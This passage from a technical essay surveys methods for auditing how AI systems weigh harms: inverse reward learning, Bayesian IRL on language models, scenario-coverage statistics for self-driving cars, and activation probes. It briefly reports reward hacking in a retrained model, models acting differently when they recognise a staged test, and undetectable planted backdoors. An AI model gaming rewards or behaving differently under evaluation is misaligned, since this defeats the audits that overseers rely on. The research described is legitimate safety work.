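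Skalse and Abate prove that, for all three behavioural assumptions, an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the environment model can put the inferred reward about half the maximum possible distance from the true one. This distance measures how differently two rewards rank policies. The proof lets the reward be any function of the state, the action and the next state. When the reward has only two coefficients, as in the example, a small error in the discount factor causes a small error in their ratio. Skalse and Abate conclude that anyone using IRL to learn preferences should be cautious and check the result.

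### A good planner or a bad one

All of these methods assume that the system is at least roughly competent at achieving high reward under its reward function. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask what an observer could infer without that assumption. They describe an agent as a pair consisting of a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns reward functions into policies and contains all of the agent's skill, errors and biases. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

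Any reward function can be paired with a planner that outputs the policy π regardless of the reward. Observing the policy therefore can't rule out any reward function, even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation.

Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair, and find that three useless pairs are among the simplest:

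- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

A short program can build each of these pairs from the policy, and no pair can be much simpler than the policy it generates. Simplicity also can't distinguish any reward function from its opposite. If a planner p and a reward function R fit the policy, so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its input before doing what p does. The two reversals cancel and add almost nothing to the length of the program. Counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem.

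The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right pair has the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any pair people would accept as a fair description of a human is more complex than the useless ones, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. This conjecture may not hold for a network trained on an explicit reward, but the proof about opposite rewards does, because it doesn't depend on the agent being human.

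In the paper's example, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker, and two opposite motives could explain the call. She may want the money and expect to win, judging by the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose, judging by his confidence.

### Why the car did not brake

The same problem arises when a car fails to brake for a pedestrian. Suppose the true chance of hitting them is 8%, and braking would bring a 20% chance of a rear-end collision. A car that estimated both risks correctly and treated hitting the pedestrian as five times as bad as a rear-end collision would compare 5 × 0.08 = 0.40 with 0.20, and brake. The table gives four explanations for why this car didn't brake and what each predicts in two further tests, both of which keep the true risk at 8%. In the first, the car has a clear view of the pedestrian for several seconds. In the second, the pedestrian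 is also standing still at the edge of the lane, so the car doesn't have to predict where they will walk.

| Explanation | Estimated risk to the pedestrian | Weight on the pedestrian | Brakes after a longer view? | Brakes for a pedestrian standing still? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-indifference | 8% | 2 | No | No |
| Late detection | 0% | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong forecast of the pedestrian's path | 3% | 5 | No | Yes |
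| Opposite reward, with a planner that picks the worst option | 8% | −2 | No | No |

The two tests can distinguish late detection from a wrong forecast, and can distinguish both from near-indifference. No test can distinguish the first row from the last, in which collisions *raise* the score and the planner always picks the action with the lower score. Most auditors would dismiss the last row, but they would do so based on their beliefs about such systems rather than on anything the car did.

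The problem also arises, more realistically, without a perverse planner. In each row, the car's choice depends on the weight multiplied by the estimated risk. The near-indifferent car has a weight of 2 and an accurate risk estimate of 0.08, which gives 2 × 0.08 = 0.16. A network that gave pedestrians a weight of 5 but estimated the risk to them at 40% of its true value would get 5 × 0.032, which is also 0.16. If it made the same proportional error everywhere, it would drive exactly like the near-indifferent car in every test, so changing the scene can expose only errors that vary from scene to scene. Similarly, a weight of zero produces the same driving as never detecting pedestrians.

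For the pedestrian, all four explanations mean the same 8% risk, so an auditor who reports only effects doesn't have to choose between them.

### Narrowing the possibilities

Observing the policy in several environments reduces the first kind of ambiguity. Skalse and Abate cite a proof of this by Cao and colleagues for policies that follow the causal-entropy model. For example, the reversed reward of +50 for hitting the pedestrian and −6.25 for missing them matches the true reward only when the chance of a collision is 4%. At 1%, its expected value is −5.7 instead of −1, so a policy that followed it would brake far too readily. Observing more environments doesn't help with the second kind, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume complete knowledge of the policy.

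To infer a reward function from behaviour, the auditor needs outside knowledge of what the system can and can't do. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumptions* for beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They argue that people must share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about each other's motives. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests benchmarking learned reward functions against psychologists' models of how people infer goals.

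An auditor can measure some of a machine's limits directly. If separate tests show that a car's sensors don't register pedestrians beyond 40 m at night, its failure to slow for one at 50 m is no evidence of how it weighs pedestrians' safety. The planner that Gagvani and colleagues built has no view behind the car, so it can't be trading a pedestrian's safety against a following driver's. Asking a language model for its probabilities, as Yamin and colleagues do, serves the same purpose, provided the model's decisions use the probabilities it states.

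These measurements usually give a range of possible weights, which the auditor should report. If a car behaves as though its ratio were 5 to 1, and tests show that it estimates pedestrian risk at between 50% and 100% of its true value, the weight on a pedestrian collision is between 5 and 10.

### The Alignment Auditor

Bayesian IRL expresses such a range as a probability distribution over reward functions. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models in *The Alignment Auditor*. They treated the prompt as the state and the whole completion as one action, so they needed neither a discount factor nor a model of the environment.

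They first created models with a known objective, by training them to avoid toxic language with a toxicity classifier as the reward. For each prompt, they paired a completion from the trained model, o⁺, with one from the same model before this training, o⁻. They then tried to recover the reward from these pairs, assuming that it had the form

R(o) = θ · φ(o)

where φ(o) is a list of numbers that summarises the text, taken from the model's internal states, and θ is a list of weights. The assumed chance that the reward favours the trained model's completion is

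P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × θ · (φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻))))

with α fixed in advance. The distribution for each weight starts as a bell curve centred on zero, and the pairs shift and narrow it. Bou and colleagues divided the pairs into five rounds and used the result of each round as the starting point for the next.

For Llama 3.2 (1B), five rounds of inference narrowed the distribution more than a single round did. The log-determinant of its covariance, which falls as the volume of plausible weightings shrinks, was −196 after one round and −897 after five. Accuracy at telling which completion came from the trained model was almost the same, at 76.0% after one round and 75.2% after five, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed any difference in how ambiguous the reward was.

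The drop is spread over many weights, so the change in each is modest. Llama 3.2 (1B) represents each piece of text with 2,048 numbers. If θ has that many weights, the standard deviation of each fell by about 16% on average. A narrower distribution also isn't necessarily more accurate. With exact calculations, splitting the same pairs into rounds would not change the final distribution, so any extra narrowing on the same data would have to come from the approximation. Bou and colleagues used an approximation that treats the weights as independent, which tends to understate uncertainty.

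Their stronger evidence comes from retraining the original model with the inferred rewards. The model trained on the first round's reward learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". This is *reward hacking*, or scoring well without doing the intended task. When trained on rewards from later rounds, the model wrote fluently, and its toxicity fell about as much as it did with the real classifier. The later rewards were therefore good enough to train on, but they may still differ from the classifier's, because different rewards can produce the same policy.

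The method also flags a text's inferred reward as unreliable when it varies widely across the plausible weightings. To test this, Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some texts and checked how well several signals identified the altered texts. They scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen altered text above an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. The toxicity classifier scored 0.55 to 0.58, the average inferred reward 0.63 to 0.70, and the variance of the reward 0.86 to 0.88.

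The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. Bou and colleagues take this to confirm that the auditor reliably recognises unfamiliar inputs. Much of the correlation follows from using a linear model, in which the variance grows automatically as a text's features move away from their average. An auditor can use the flag to detect unusual text, but not ordinary text for which the linear formula is wrong.

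The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and a classifier replaced human judgement. Accuracy was about 73% in a second test, on helpfulness. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a linear reward is too restrictive for complex behaviour and that the results depend on the quality of the features. Because the pairs compare a model with an earlier version of itself, the inferred reward describes only what the extra training changed.

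The main gap for an audit of tradeoffs is that the weights belong to unnamed features. No feature stands for harm to a particular group, so the auditor can't divide one weight by another to get an exchange rate. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, leaves this gap in place. It concentrates on the pairs that the inferred reward gets wrong or scores almost equally, and reports that this recovers the training objective better than earlier IRL methods do. *IR³* (2026) breaks the inferred reward into features to find those responsible for reward hacking, and notes that few researchers have used IRL to audit finished language models.

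*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) comes closer to describing a tradeoff in terms a person can read. Its method searches for objectives, such as conciseness in summaries, that a person could score from a written description and whose scores change predictably during training. It then estimates a weight for each objective. The method needs copies of the model saved throughout training, which a developer could provide but an outside auditor would rarely have.

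## What a coverage argument can show

Whichever method an auditor uses to estimate a policy's weighting, the estimate comes from a limited set of scenarios, and the system will meet others. Developers often bridge that gap with a *coverage argument*, which claims that a system is acceptable because the tests it passed span the situations it will meet. For a car, those situations make up the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which engineers designed the system to work, such as city streets in any weather except snow. The argument runs:

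1. The test scenarios span the operational design domain.
2. The policy behaved acceptably in every test.
3. Therefore, the policy will behave acceptably in use.

Besides these two premises, the conclusion requires that the policy treat each untested scenario like the tested ones around it, and that the policy on the road be the same one that was tested. The second premise also assumes that testers can recognise acceptable behaviour, which is much harder when the policy must choose between two harms than when it can avoid a collision.

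### Counting the scenarios

Suppose testers describe each scenario by 12 factors, such as the pedestrian's distance from the kerb, the gap to the car behind and the wetness of the road, and allow five values for each. That gives 5^12, or about 244 million, scenarios. If each lasts a minute, running them all takes 465 years of simulated driving. A large developer could spread the work over thousands of computers. But five values per factor make a coarse grid, and ten would raise the count to a trillion.

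A coarse grid of tests can miss the point at which a policy changes its behaviour. If the tests place the following car at 5, 15 and 25 metres, a policy that does not brake for pedestrians when that car is within 14 metres gets the same results as one with a threshold of 6 metres. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) gives this arbitrary division of continuous quantities as one reason to doubt coverage scores.

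*Combinatorial testing* reduces the number of tests by relying on an observation about software, that most faults depend on only a few factors at once. Testers use a *covering array*, a set of tests in which every combination of values for any two factors, or any three, appears at least once. Four yes-or-no factors have 16 combinations, but five tests cover every pair:

| Test | Pedestrian at the kerb | Car close behind | Road | Light |
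|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Wet | Night |
| 2 | No | No | Dry | Day |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Dry | Day |
| 4 | Yes | No | Wet | Day |
| 5 | Yes | No | Dry | Night |

A policy could brake for the pedestrian unless a car is close behind and the road is wet. It would pass, because it brakes in tests 3, 4 and 5. No test combines the pedestrian, the car close behind and the wet road, the only situation where this policy puts avoiding a rear-end collision ahead of protecting the pedestrian.

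The US standards institute NIST publishes tables of small covering arrays, but notes that the smallest possible size is generally unknown. With 12 factors of five values each, there are 66 pairs of factors and 1,650 pairs of values. Each test covers 66 pairs of values, so a few dozen tests can cover them all. But any three factors have 125 combinations of values, so 40 tests can cover at most 32% of them.

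Covering every combination of any three settings takes more tests, but still far fewer than testing every combination of all the settings. In an example from NIST (2016), ten on-off settings have 1,024 combinations, but thirteen tests are enough to include every combination of any three.

An audit of tradeoffs usually needs to cover combinations of at least three factors. Two factors, such as the pedestrian's position and the gap to the vehicle behind, are needed to create a conflict between harms. Testing whether the exchange rate between those harms changes with the road surface, or with the pedestrian's age, requires a third. The observation that few factors matter comes from conventional software, and it may not hold for a neural network that mixes all its inputs.

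Covering arrays are also poorly suited to locating an indifference point. Any two of the five tests above differ in at least two factors, so no two of them form the counterfactual pair needed to locate one. The array can still reveal that a policy fails somewhere.

### What coverage tools measure

Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) write in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* that most coverage arguments count one factor at a time or combinations of two or three. Their own tool turns a moment of traffic into a graph. Each road user is a node, and each link records whether one is following another, travelling alongside it or approaching from the opposite direction. It then searches each graph for 18 typical patterns, such as a car cutting in or a line of cars at an intersection.

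Mühlenstädt and Bause applied the tool to 17,000 recorded scenes from six American cities and 2,050 scenes from the CARLA simulator. The patterns reached an overall coverage of 62%. One pattern, in which a vehicle pulls out of its lane at an intersection, appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes and 0.3% of the simulated ones. Simple following appeared in 31.8% of the real scenes and 42.3% of the simulated ones. The tool shows that a developer who tested only on the simulated scenes would have had little evidence about the harder pattern.

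*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) estimates coverage from what a car's own sensors have already processed. The researchers used 90,000 short scenes from a working fleet and 68 types of traffic conflict, such as turning across another vehicle's path. They trained a vision-language model on a small labelled set, used it to label 80,000 more scenes, and trained a much smaller network to reproduce those labels. The small network takes about 7 seconds per scene, compared with 10 to 15 minutes for a person. On 2,000 test scenes it had an average recall of 0.79, so it missed roughly a fifth of the conflicts. Its errors partly reflect those of the larger model whose labels it learned to reproduce.

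Both tools measure which situations a dataset contains, not what the policy did in them. Their categories also describe traffic geometry rather than who could get hurt. None of the 18 patterns requires a pedestrian or a cyclist, so a test set could include all of them without any pedestrians.

A coverage score depends on someone's list of factors, and that list can omit the one that matters. An auditor who asked a language model about every pair of Trhlik and colleagues' 50 outcomes without adding any context would cover all the pairs but miss the effect of context. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, write that developers of automated vehicles inevitably have gaps in their knowledge of the environment, so the specification is incomplete, and therefore the testing is too.

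### From passed tests to a failure rate

Statistics offers a way to generalise from tests without listing every factor. Suppose a policy fails in a fraction θ of the scenarios it meets in use, and testers draw n of those scenarios at random. The chance that it passes all of them is (1 − θ)^n. The 95% upper bound on θ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − θ)^n = 0.05, so θ ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 300 passes without a failure, the bound is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%.

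The rule of three requires test cases drawn independently and at random from actual use. Testers choose the rows of a covering array for their variety, so 40 passes on such an array don't show that the failure rate is below 3/40 or any other figure.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to miles driven. Human drivers in the United States were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The table shows how far automated cars would have to drive to support three claims about deaths, and how long 100 cars would take driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

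| Claim, at 95% confidence | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is at most the human rate (no deaths in testing) | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| The rate is below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 500 years |

Accepting a 50% chance of success cuts the last figure to 5 billion. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such models use the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes another method for fleets with up to ten fatal crashes. The objection makes little difference to the 5 billion figure, because a fleet would have about 43 deaths over that distance. It matters more for much safer cars. A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would still have a 45% chance of failing the simplest test, which is to complete 275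 million miles without a death.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive that far before releasing cars to the public. Waymo has since driven almost that far, but mostly with paying passengers. Waymo counts 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone in its 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, compared with 58 expected with human drivers. The 95% upper bound for a count of 3 is about 8, still far below 58, so the evidence of improvement is strong for serious crashes.

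That evidence applies to surface streets, where Waymo makes the comparison. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on a Californian freeway on 5 November 2026. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt, but the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. The cars had a good average over hundreds of millions of miles and still made repeated mistakes in one unusual situation.

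### Why full coverage leaves the risk unknown

Zhao and colleagues define the probability of failure per scenario as an integral over every scenario x in the operational design domain:

θ = ∫ I(x) × Op(x) dx

I(x) is 1 if the policy fails in scenario x and 0 if it doesn't. Op(x) is the *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the scenarios the system encounters in use. A coverage score records which scenarios the testers have tried and doesn't involve Op(x).

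Suppose testers divide the domain into 1,000 cells and run one scenario in each, and the policy fails only in one cell, in 10% of its scenarios. The policy has a 90% chance of passing that cell's single test, in which case the testers report 100% coverage with no failures. θ is one in a million if the cell makes up 0.001% of driving, and one in a hundred if it makes up 10%. Two systems with the same perfect score can therefore differ by a factor of 10,000 in *residual risk*, the probability of failure in use that remains after testing.

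Finding and fixing more faults doesn't necessarily reduce that risk by much either. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure once in 5,000 years of operation on average. Fixing 100 of these prevents one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single bug that causes a failure every 5 years prevents ten times as many. A test suite designed to cover strange situations may find mostly rare faults, whereas ordinary driving tends to expose the common ones.

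To compare the two approaches, Zhao and colleagues model a car with one fault, which the developer repairs completely if testing finds it. If the fault causes failure in a fraction q of scenarios in use, the expected failure probability after t random scenarios is

q × (1 − q)^t

With designed scenarios, the chance that every test misses the fault replaces (1 − q)^t. If each test has the same probability d of exposing the fault, designed scenarios do better only when d is greater than q.

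In an invented example based on their second case, the fault occurs in only one of 100 types of scenario and causes failure in 1% of scenarios of that type. The developer can run 10,000 tests, either drawn at random from use or divided equally among the types.

| Share of driving made up by the faulty type | Random tests find the fault | Designed tests find the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
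| 20% | Almost 100% | 63% |

Designed tests work better than random driving when the dangerous type is rare, because random driving hardly ever reaches it. When the type is common, designed tests waste 99% of the testing effort on other types. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better. The developer would have to know where the fault is to choose correctly, which is a good reason to use both.

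### Why tradeoffs are harder to cover than collisions

The operational profile gives almost no weight to situations in which the policy must choose between serious harms. If one scenario in 10 million forces such a choice, and the policy chooses unacceptably every time, θ rises by only one in 10 million. A developer could estimate θ very accurately and still have no evidence about those choices.

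Milder tradeoffs are common, but a single test rarely reveals them. In the earlier overtaking example, close passes seriously injured 12 cyclists per million situations and wide passes injured 3. A simulation of 1,000 passes would probably record no injuries in either case, so a test suite that counts only crashes would give both policies a perfect score. An auditor can detect the difference only by recording how much room the car leaves and estimating the risk from that.

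Driving more miles doesn't solve this problem quickly. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, an auditor needs about 96 events, or (1.96 / 0.2)², to estimate any failure rate to within 20%. Waymo's cars had 9 injury crashes with cyclists in 271.3 million miles, so at that rate 96 would take 2.9 billion miles. Even then, the auditor would know how often cyclists get hurt but not how much weight the policy gives them.

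### The missing pass mark

To evaluate I(x) in the integral, someone has to decide what counts as a failure. Zhao and colleagues leave this open, so that an assessor can count crashes, deaths, near misses or human takeovers. For a tradeoff, the definition has to include a view about how the harms compare.

Suppose a car has a 3% chance of hitting a pedestrian if it drives on and a 20% chance of a rear-end collision if it brakes. The car drives on. An assessor who considers hitting the pedestrian 5 times as bad as a rear-end collision scores driving on at 0.15 and braking at 0.20, and records a pass. An assessor who considers it 10 times as bad scores driving on at 0.30 and braking at 0.20, and records a failure. If every case in the suite is like this one, the measured failure rate is 0% for the first assessor and 100% for the second, even though they agree about everything the car did.

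Expert opinion can also conflict with the law, as it did about overtaking the cyclist in the CARE-Drive study. Safety standards don't supply the missing weights. Loba and colleagues quote an automotive definition of unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". A developer who relies on that definition still has to find out what those concepts imply for a cyclist and a passenger.

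An auditor can avoid some of the disagreement by testing for faults that almost any weighting would condemn:

- The policy chooses an action that is worse for everyone than another available action.
- A nuisance edit reverses its choice between two harms.
- Its choice changes when two people swap places and differ only in a trait that should be irrelevant.

An auditor can run these tests without an agreed exchange rate, but they can't establish that a policy's rate is acceptable. A policy that always protected its passengers, however much this harmed others, could pass all three. Where the law sets a limit on a tradeoff, the auditor can use that limit as a pass mark.

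### When the policy changes

The usual calculations assume that the failure rate stays constant while the miles accumulate. Zhao and colleagues note that software updates or a changing environment can break this assumption. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom Sataua interviewed, made the same point about Waymo, whose software and vehicles have changed since it drove many of its miles.

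The loss of evidence can be large. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and its developer changes the policy every month, each version covers about 17 million miles. Even if no one dies, the 3/n bound for one version alone is about 17 deaths per 100 million miles, or 16 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

Discarding all earlier miles is too strict, because successive versions usually have much in common. Zhao and colleagues describe Bayesian methods that combine new data with cautious assumptions about earlier knowledge. One such assumption is that a system is probably no worse than one with a known record. That may be reasonable for crashes, which developers work to reduce, but it is harder to defend for an exchange rate, because perhaps nobody has monitored it. Retraining a network to recognise construction zones adjusts parameters that also affect how much room it leaves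 a cyclist, so the crash rate could improve while the exchange rate shifts.

### Using coverage within its limits

A developer can rerun a scenario suite on every version of a policy. If an update moves the indifference point between a pedestrian and a following car from 4% to 6%, a fixed set of paired scenarios can reveal the shift in hours, whereas injury data from a fleet might take years to show it. An auditor can detect this change even if people disagree about which value is right.

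Most of those reruns take place in simulation, so the simulator also needs to be checked. Zhao and colleagues propose comparing failure rates on the road and in the simulator. In their example, 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%) end in a near miss. They require 95% confidence that the rates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but these results give only 83%. After the developer improves the simulator, the simulated rate is 2.9% and the confidence just exceeds 95%.

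A margin of 2 points is wide for a rate of 3.4%. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that equal rates can come from different failures. Comparing the indifference points found in the two settings would be better for an audit of tradeoffs.

Coverage also helps to organise a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Loba and colleagues, who say such arguments are expected under regulation and standards, separate the argument that developers have reduced each risk from the argument that readers should trust the evidence of that reduction. A passed test belongs to the first argument, but a coverage score fits better in the second, where it can show that the testers didn't avoid difficult situations.

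A coverage argument becomes much stronger when testers add data on how often each situation occurs. Zhao and colleagues rewrite the integral as a sum over types of scenario:

θ = sum of θ_i × Op_i

where θ_i is the failure rate within type i and Op_i is the share of scenarios in use that belong to that type. In an invented example, an auditor tests whether a car slows for a pedestrian who is about to cross. Within each type, the auditor draws scenarios at random from those the fleet has met, and the car fails none of them.

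| Conditions | Share of encounters | Tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Contribution to θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Rain or darkness | 9.9% | 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 0.1% | 30 | 10% | 0.01% |

The contributions add up to 0.11%. Each bound has 95% confidence, so the confidence that all three hold together is at least 85%. The total doesn't show that the car might ignore one in ten people in fog, so the auditor should report the rows as well.

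Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, use real images to demonstrate the problem. The object detector they tested found 65% of the people in a public driving dataset. That figure is based on 24,650 examples, so its statistical uncertainty is tiny. The detector had only 22 examples in fog at dawn or dusk and found 5. They estimate a 25% detection rate for those conditions, and a conventional 95% interval runs from about 8% to 45%.

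Their method makes a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, then weights these estimates by how often each combination occurs. The overall estimate is still 65%, but its stated uncertainty is 21 times as large as when all the examples are pooled. Herd and colleagues suggest that a developer could respond to the fog result by collecting more data or keeping the system off the road in those conditions.

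The same approach can support a limited claim about a tradeoff. An auditor might report that one version of a policy had an exchange rate between 4 and 6 rear-end collisions per pedestrian collision in every condition tested, which covered speeds up to 50 km/h and a following car 5 to 30 metres behind. The auditor might also report that those conditions account for 98% of the fleet's recorded encounters with pedestrians. Readers can decide whether a rate of 4 to 6 is acceptable. The developer can test the remaining 2% separately or exclude it from the operational design domain, and has to update the 98% figure as the fleet moves to new roads.

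## What observed behaviour leaves undetermined, and what internal evidence adds

Even an auditor who knew exactly how a policy behaved in every tested condition would still have to predict its behaviour in untested ones. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out the limits of such predictions in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*.

Bellot and colleagues make assumptions that favour the observer. The agent has a *world model*, a set of cause-and-effect rules that, together with chance, determine what follows from each action. It always takes the action with the highest expected utility under those rules. It is also competent, meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of every action in its training environment. The observer has unlimited data from that environment, including the results of every available action, and knows the utility of each result. Bellot and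 colleagues claim only that such a model can represent how an AI system makes decisions, not that the system literally contains one.

An auditor of harms usually doesn't know the utility, because its weights are what the auditor is trying to find, and many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The uncertainty that Bellot and colleagues describe would remain even if the auditor knew the utility.

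### Two world models that fit the same data

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, but the observer can't tell which type a patient is and sees only the patient's blood pressure and whether the treatment worked. Doctors then start giving every patient a second drug that brings their blood pressure into the good range. The table shows which treatments work for each type before and after this change, according to two possible world models.

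| Patient type | Original blood pressure | Works before the second drug | Works with it, first model | Works with it, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | B | B | B |
| 2 | Poor | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Poor | A | B | A |
| 4 | Good | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Poor | Neither | B | A |
| Success rates | | A 40%, B 60% | A 20%, B 80% | A 80%, B 40% |

The two models make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already good. They differ on how the other three types would do with good blood pressure, which nobody has observed. Before the second drug, both models predict every result correctly and rank B higher on average, so no amount of data from that period can distinguish them. Afterwards, an agent with the first model would choose B and an agent with the second would choose A.

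### When an observer can rule out an action

Bellot and colleagues' first theorem covers what an observer can rule out after someone fixes a variable, as the second drug fixes blood pressure. The observer can rule out an action if and only if the worst case for some alternative, among all the world models that fit the data, is better than the best case for that action.

In the example, 40% of patients already had good blood pressure. Half of them, or 20% of all patients, recovered with treatment A, and all of them recovered with B. The data don't show how the remaining 60% would respond with good blood pressure. Treatment A could therefore work for 20% to 80% of patients once everyone takes the second drug, and B for 40% to 100%. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

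If a share p of patients already had the condition that the intervention creates, and the treatments worked for shares a and b of those patients, the observer can rule out A only if

p × b > p × a + (1 − p)

The data show that B is better only if its observed advantage would remain even if every unknown response favoured A. If the observed response rates are a = 50% for A and b = 100% for B, then p, the share of patients whose responses are known, would have to be more than two thirds. If p is one half or less, no observed result could rule out either treatment as the better one.

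Weaker assumptions widen the ranges. In the example, B's worst case is 40 percentage points below A's best case. The gap grows to 55 points if the agent's beliefs about its training environment can be wrong by up to 10 points for any event. It is 64 points if the agent pursues a proxy for recovery that is guaranteed to match the observed outcome in only 90% of the cases where a treatment worked. If the agent learns that some part of the environment has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any action, whatever the earlier data showed. Data from several environments narrow the ranges.

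### Fairness and harm in the agent's own model

Bellot and colleagues also asked what an observer can infer about the agent's own view of fairness. They compare the expected utility of people in one group with what it would have been, according to the agent's world model, if those people had belonged to another group and received the same decision. If utility runs from 0 to 1 and the group's average is 0.7, the difference could be anything from −0.7 to +0.3. The range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour that the agent's decisions are unfair, or close to fair, by its own model.

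An auditor can use a counterfactual pair to show that changing one trait in an applicant's description changes the decision, which may be all that a regulator needs. But the fairness comparison concerns how the decision would have turned out if the applicant had lived as a member of another group, and nobody can observe that.

An auditor can learn more from behaviour about harm, which Bellot and colleagues define by comparison with a default action. Suppose that, before the second drug, A is the default and the agent chooses B. B harms the patients for whom A would have worked and B doesn't. Since A works for 40% of patients, B harms at most 40%, and possibly none. Taking blood pressure into account lowers the maximum to 20% of all patients, because B works for everyone whose blood pressure is good, and A works for only a third of the 60% whose blood pressure is poor. As with wide and close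 passes, the auditor can't get an exact figure.

### A known weighting on an untested road

Even perfect data from the tested conditions may give an auditor only bounds on the tradeoff in an untested one. In an invented example, an auditor has established that a car weights a collision with a pedestrian 5 times as heavily as a rear-end collision, and that its risk estimates are accurate on dry and wet roads, but nobody has tested it on ice. On one icy street, braking brings a 20% chance of a rear-end collision, but the car's estimate could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, so it will start to brake when the risk to the pedestrian reaches somewhere between 4% and 12%. Measured in true risks, its exchange rate on ice is between 5 to 1 and 1.7 to 1, although its weights haven't changed.

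The auditor can remove this uncertainty by testing the car on ice, in a simulator or on a proving ground. The bounds matter for conditions that the auditor can't stage or hasn't thought of.

Models may act differently when they recognise a staged test, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues occasionally saw signs of such recognition in their experiments (*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, 2026). Tests can also miss planted behaviour. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that such behaviour can be computationally infeasible to detect by querying a model, and for some simple networks even by inspecting the whole model (*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, 2022).

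### Reading utilities from activations

Evidence from inside a network could, in principle, distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour, such as a low weight on pedestrians' safety and a low estimate of the risk to them. If the network represents the two separately, an auditor who could find both would know which was too low.

Researchers usually start with *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of activations, with the weights chosen to predict some quantity. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to language models' choices between pairs of outcomes, then trained probes to predict each outcome's utility from the activations produced by its description alone. The probes' accuracy on held-out choices rose with model size, and in the largest models it approached that of the utilities fitted directly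 to the answers.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, did the same for choices between tasks that the model would then carry out. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma 3 (27B) and 0.94 for Qwen 3.5 (122B). When the researchers tested the probe on tasks from topics they had left out of its training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

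A probe can be accurate without detecting anything the model uses to choose. If a model prefers mathematics to advertising copy, a probe that detects the topic will predict many of its choices. Gilg and colleagues checked for this by training a second probe on a separate network that only encodes text. It was less accurate than the probes on the models. They also prompted Gemma to play an evil character. The original probe had scored harmful tasks 4.5 points below harmless ones, but under the new prompt it scored them 1.2 points above. The text-only probe still scored harmful tasks lower. Gemma's activations therefore reflected a change in preference that the text-only probe missed.

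In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) gave Gemma 2 (9B) a game in which one choice would supposedly bring it pain or pleasure. Probes separated the pain prompts from the pleasure prompts perfectly, starting in the network's first layers. This perfect score may mean little, because the prompts contained the words "pain" and "pleasure" and the researchers scored the probes on the same prompts they had used to fit them. Adding the pain–pleasure direction to the activations shifted the model's choice only modestly, and only when the added amount was large.

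Probe accuracy also depends on how researchers test the probe. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) initially reported 84.5% accuracy for a linear probe that identified which of two replies a person had preferred. The revised figure is about 61%. The probe predicted human preferences rather than the model's own, but an auditor who compares pairs of outcomes could make similar testing mistakes.

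### Changing a represented value

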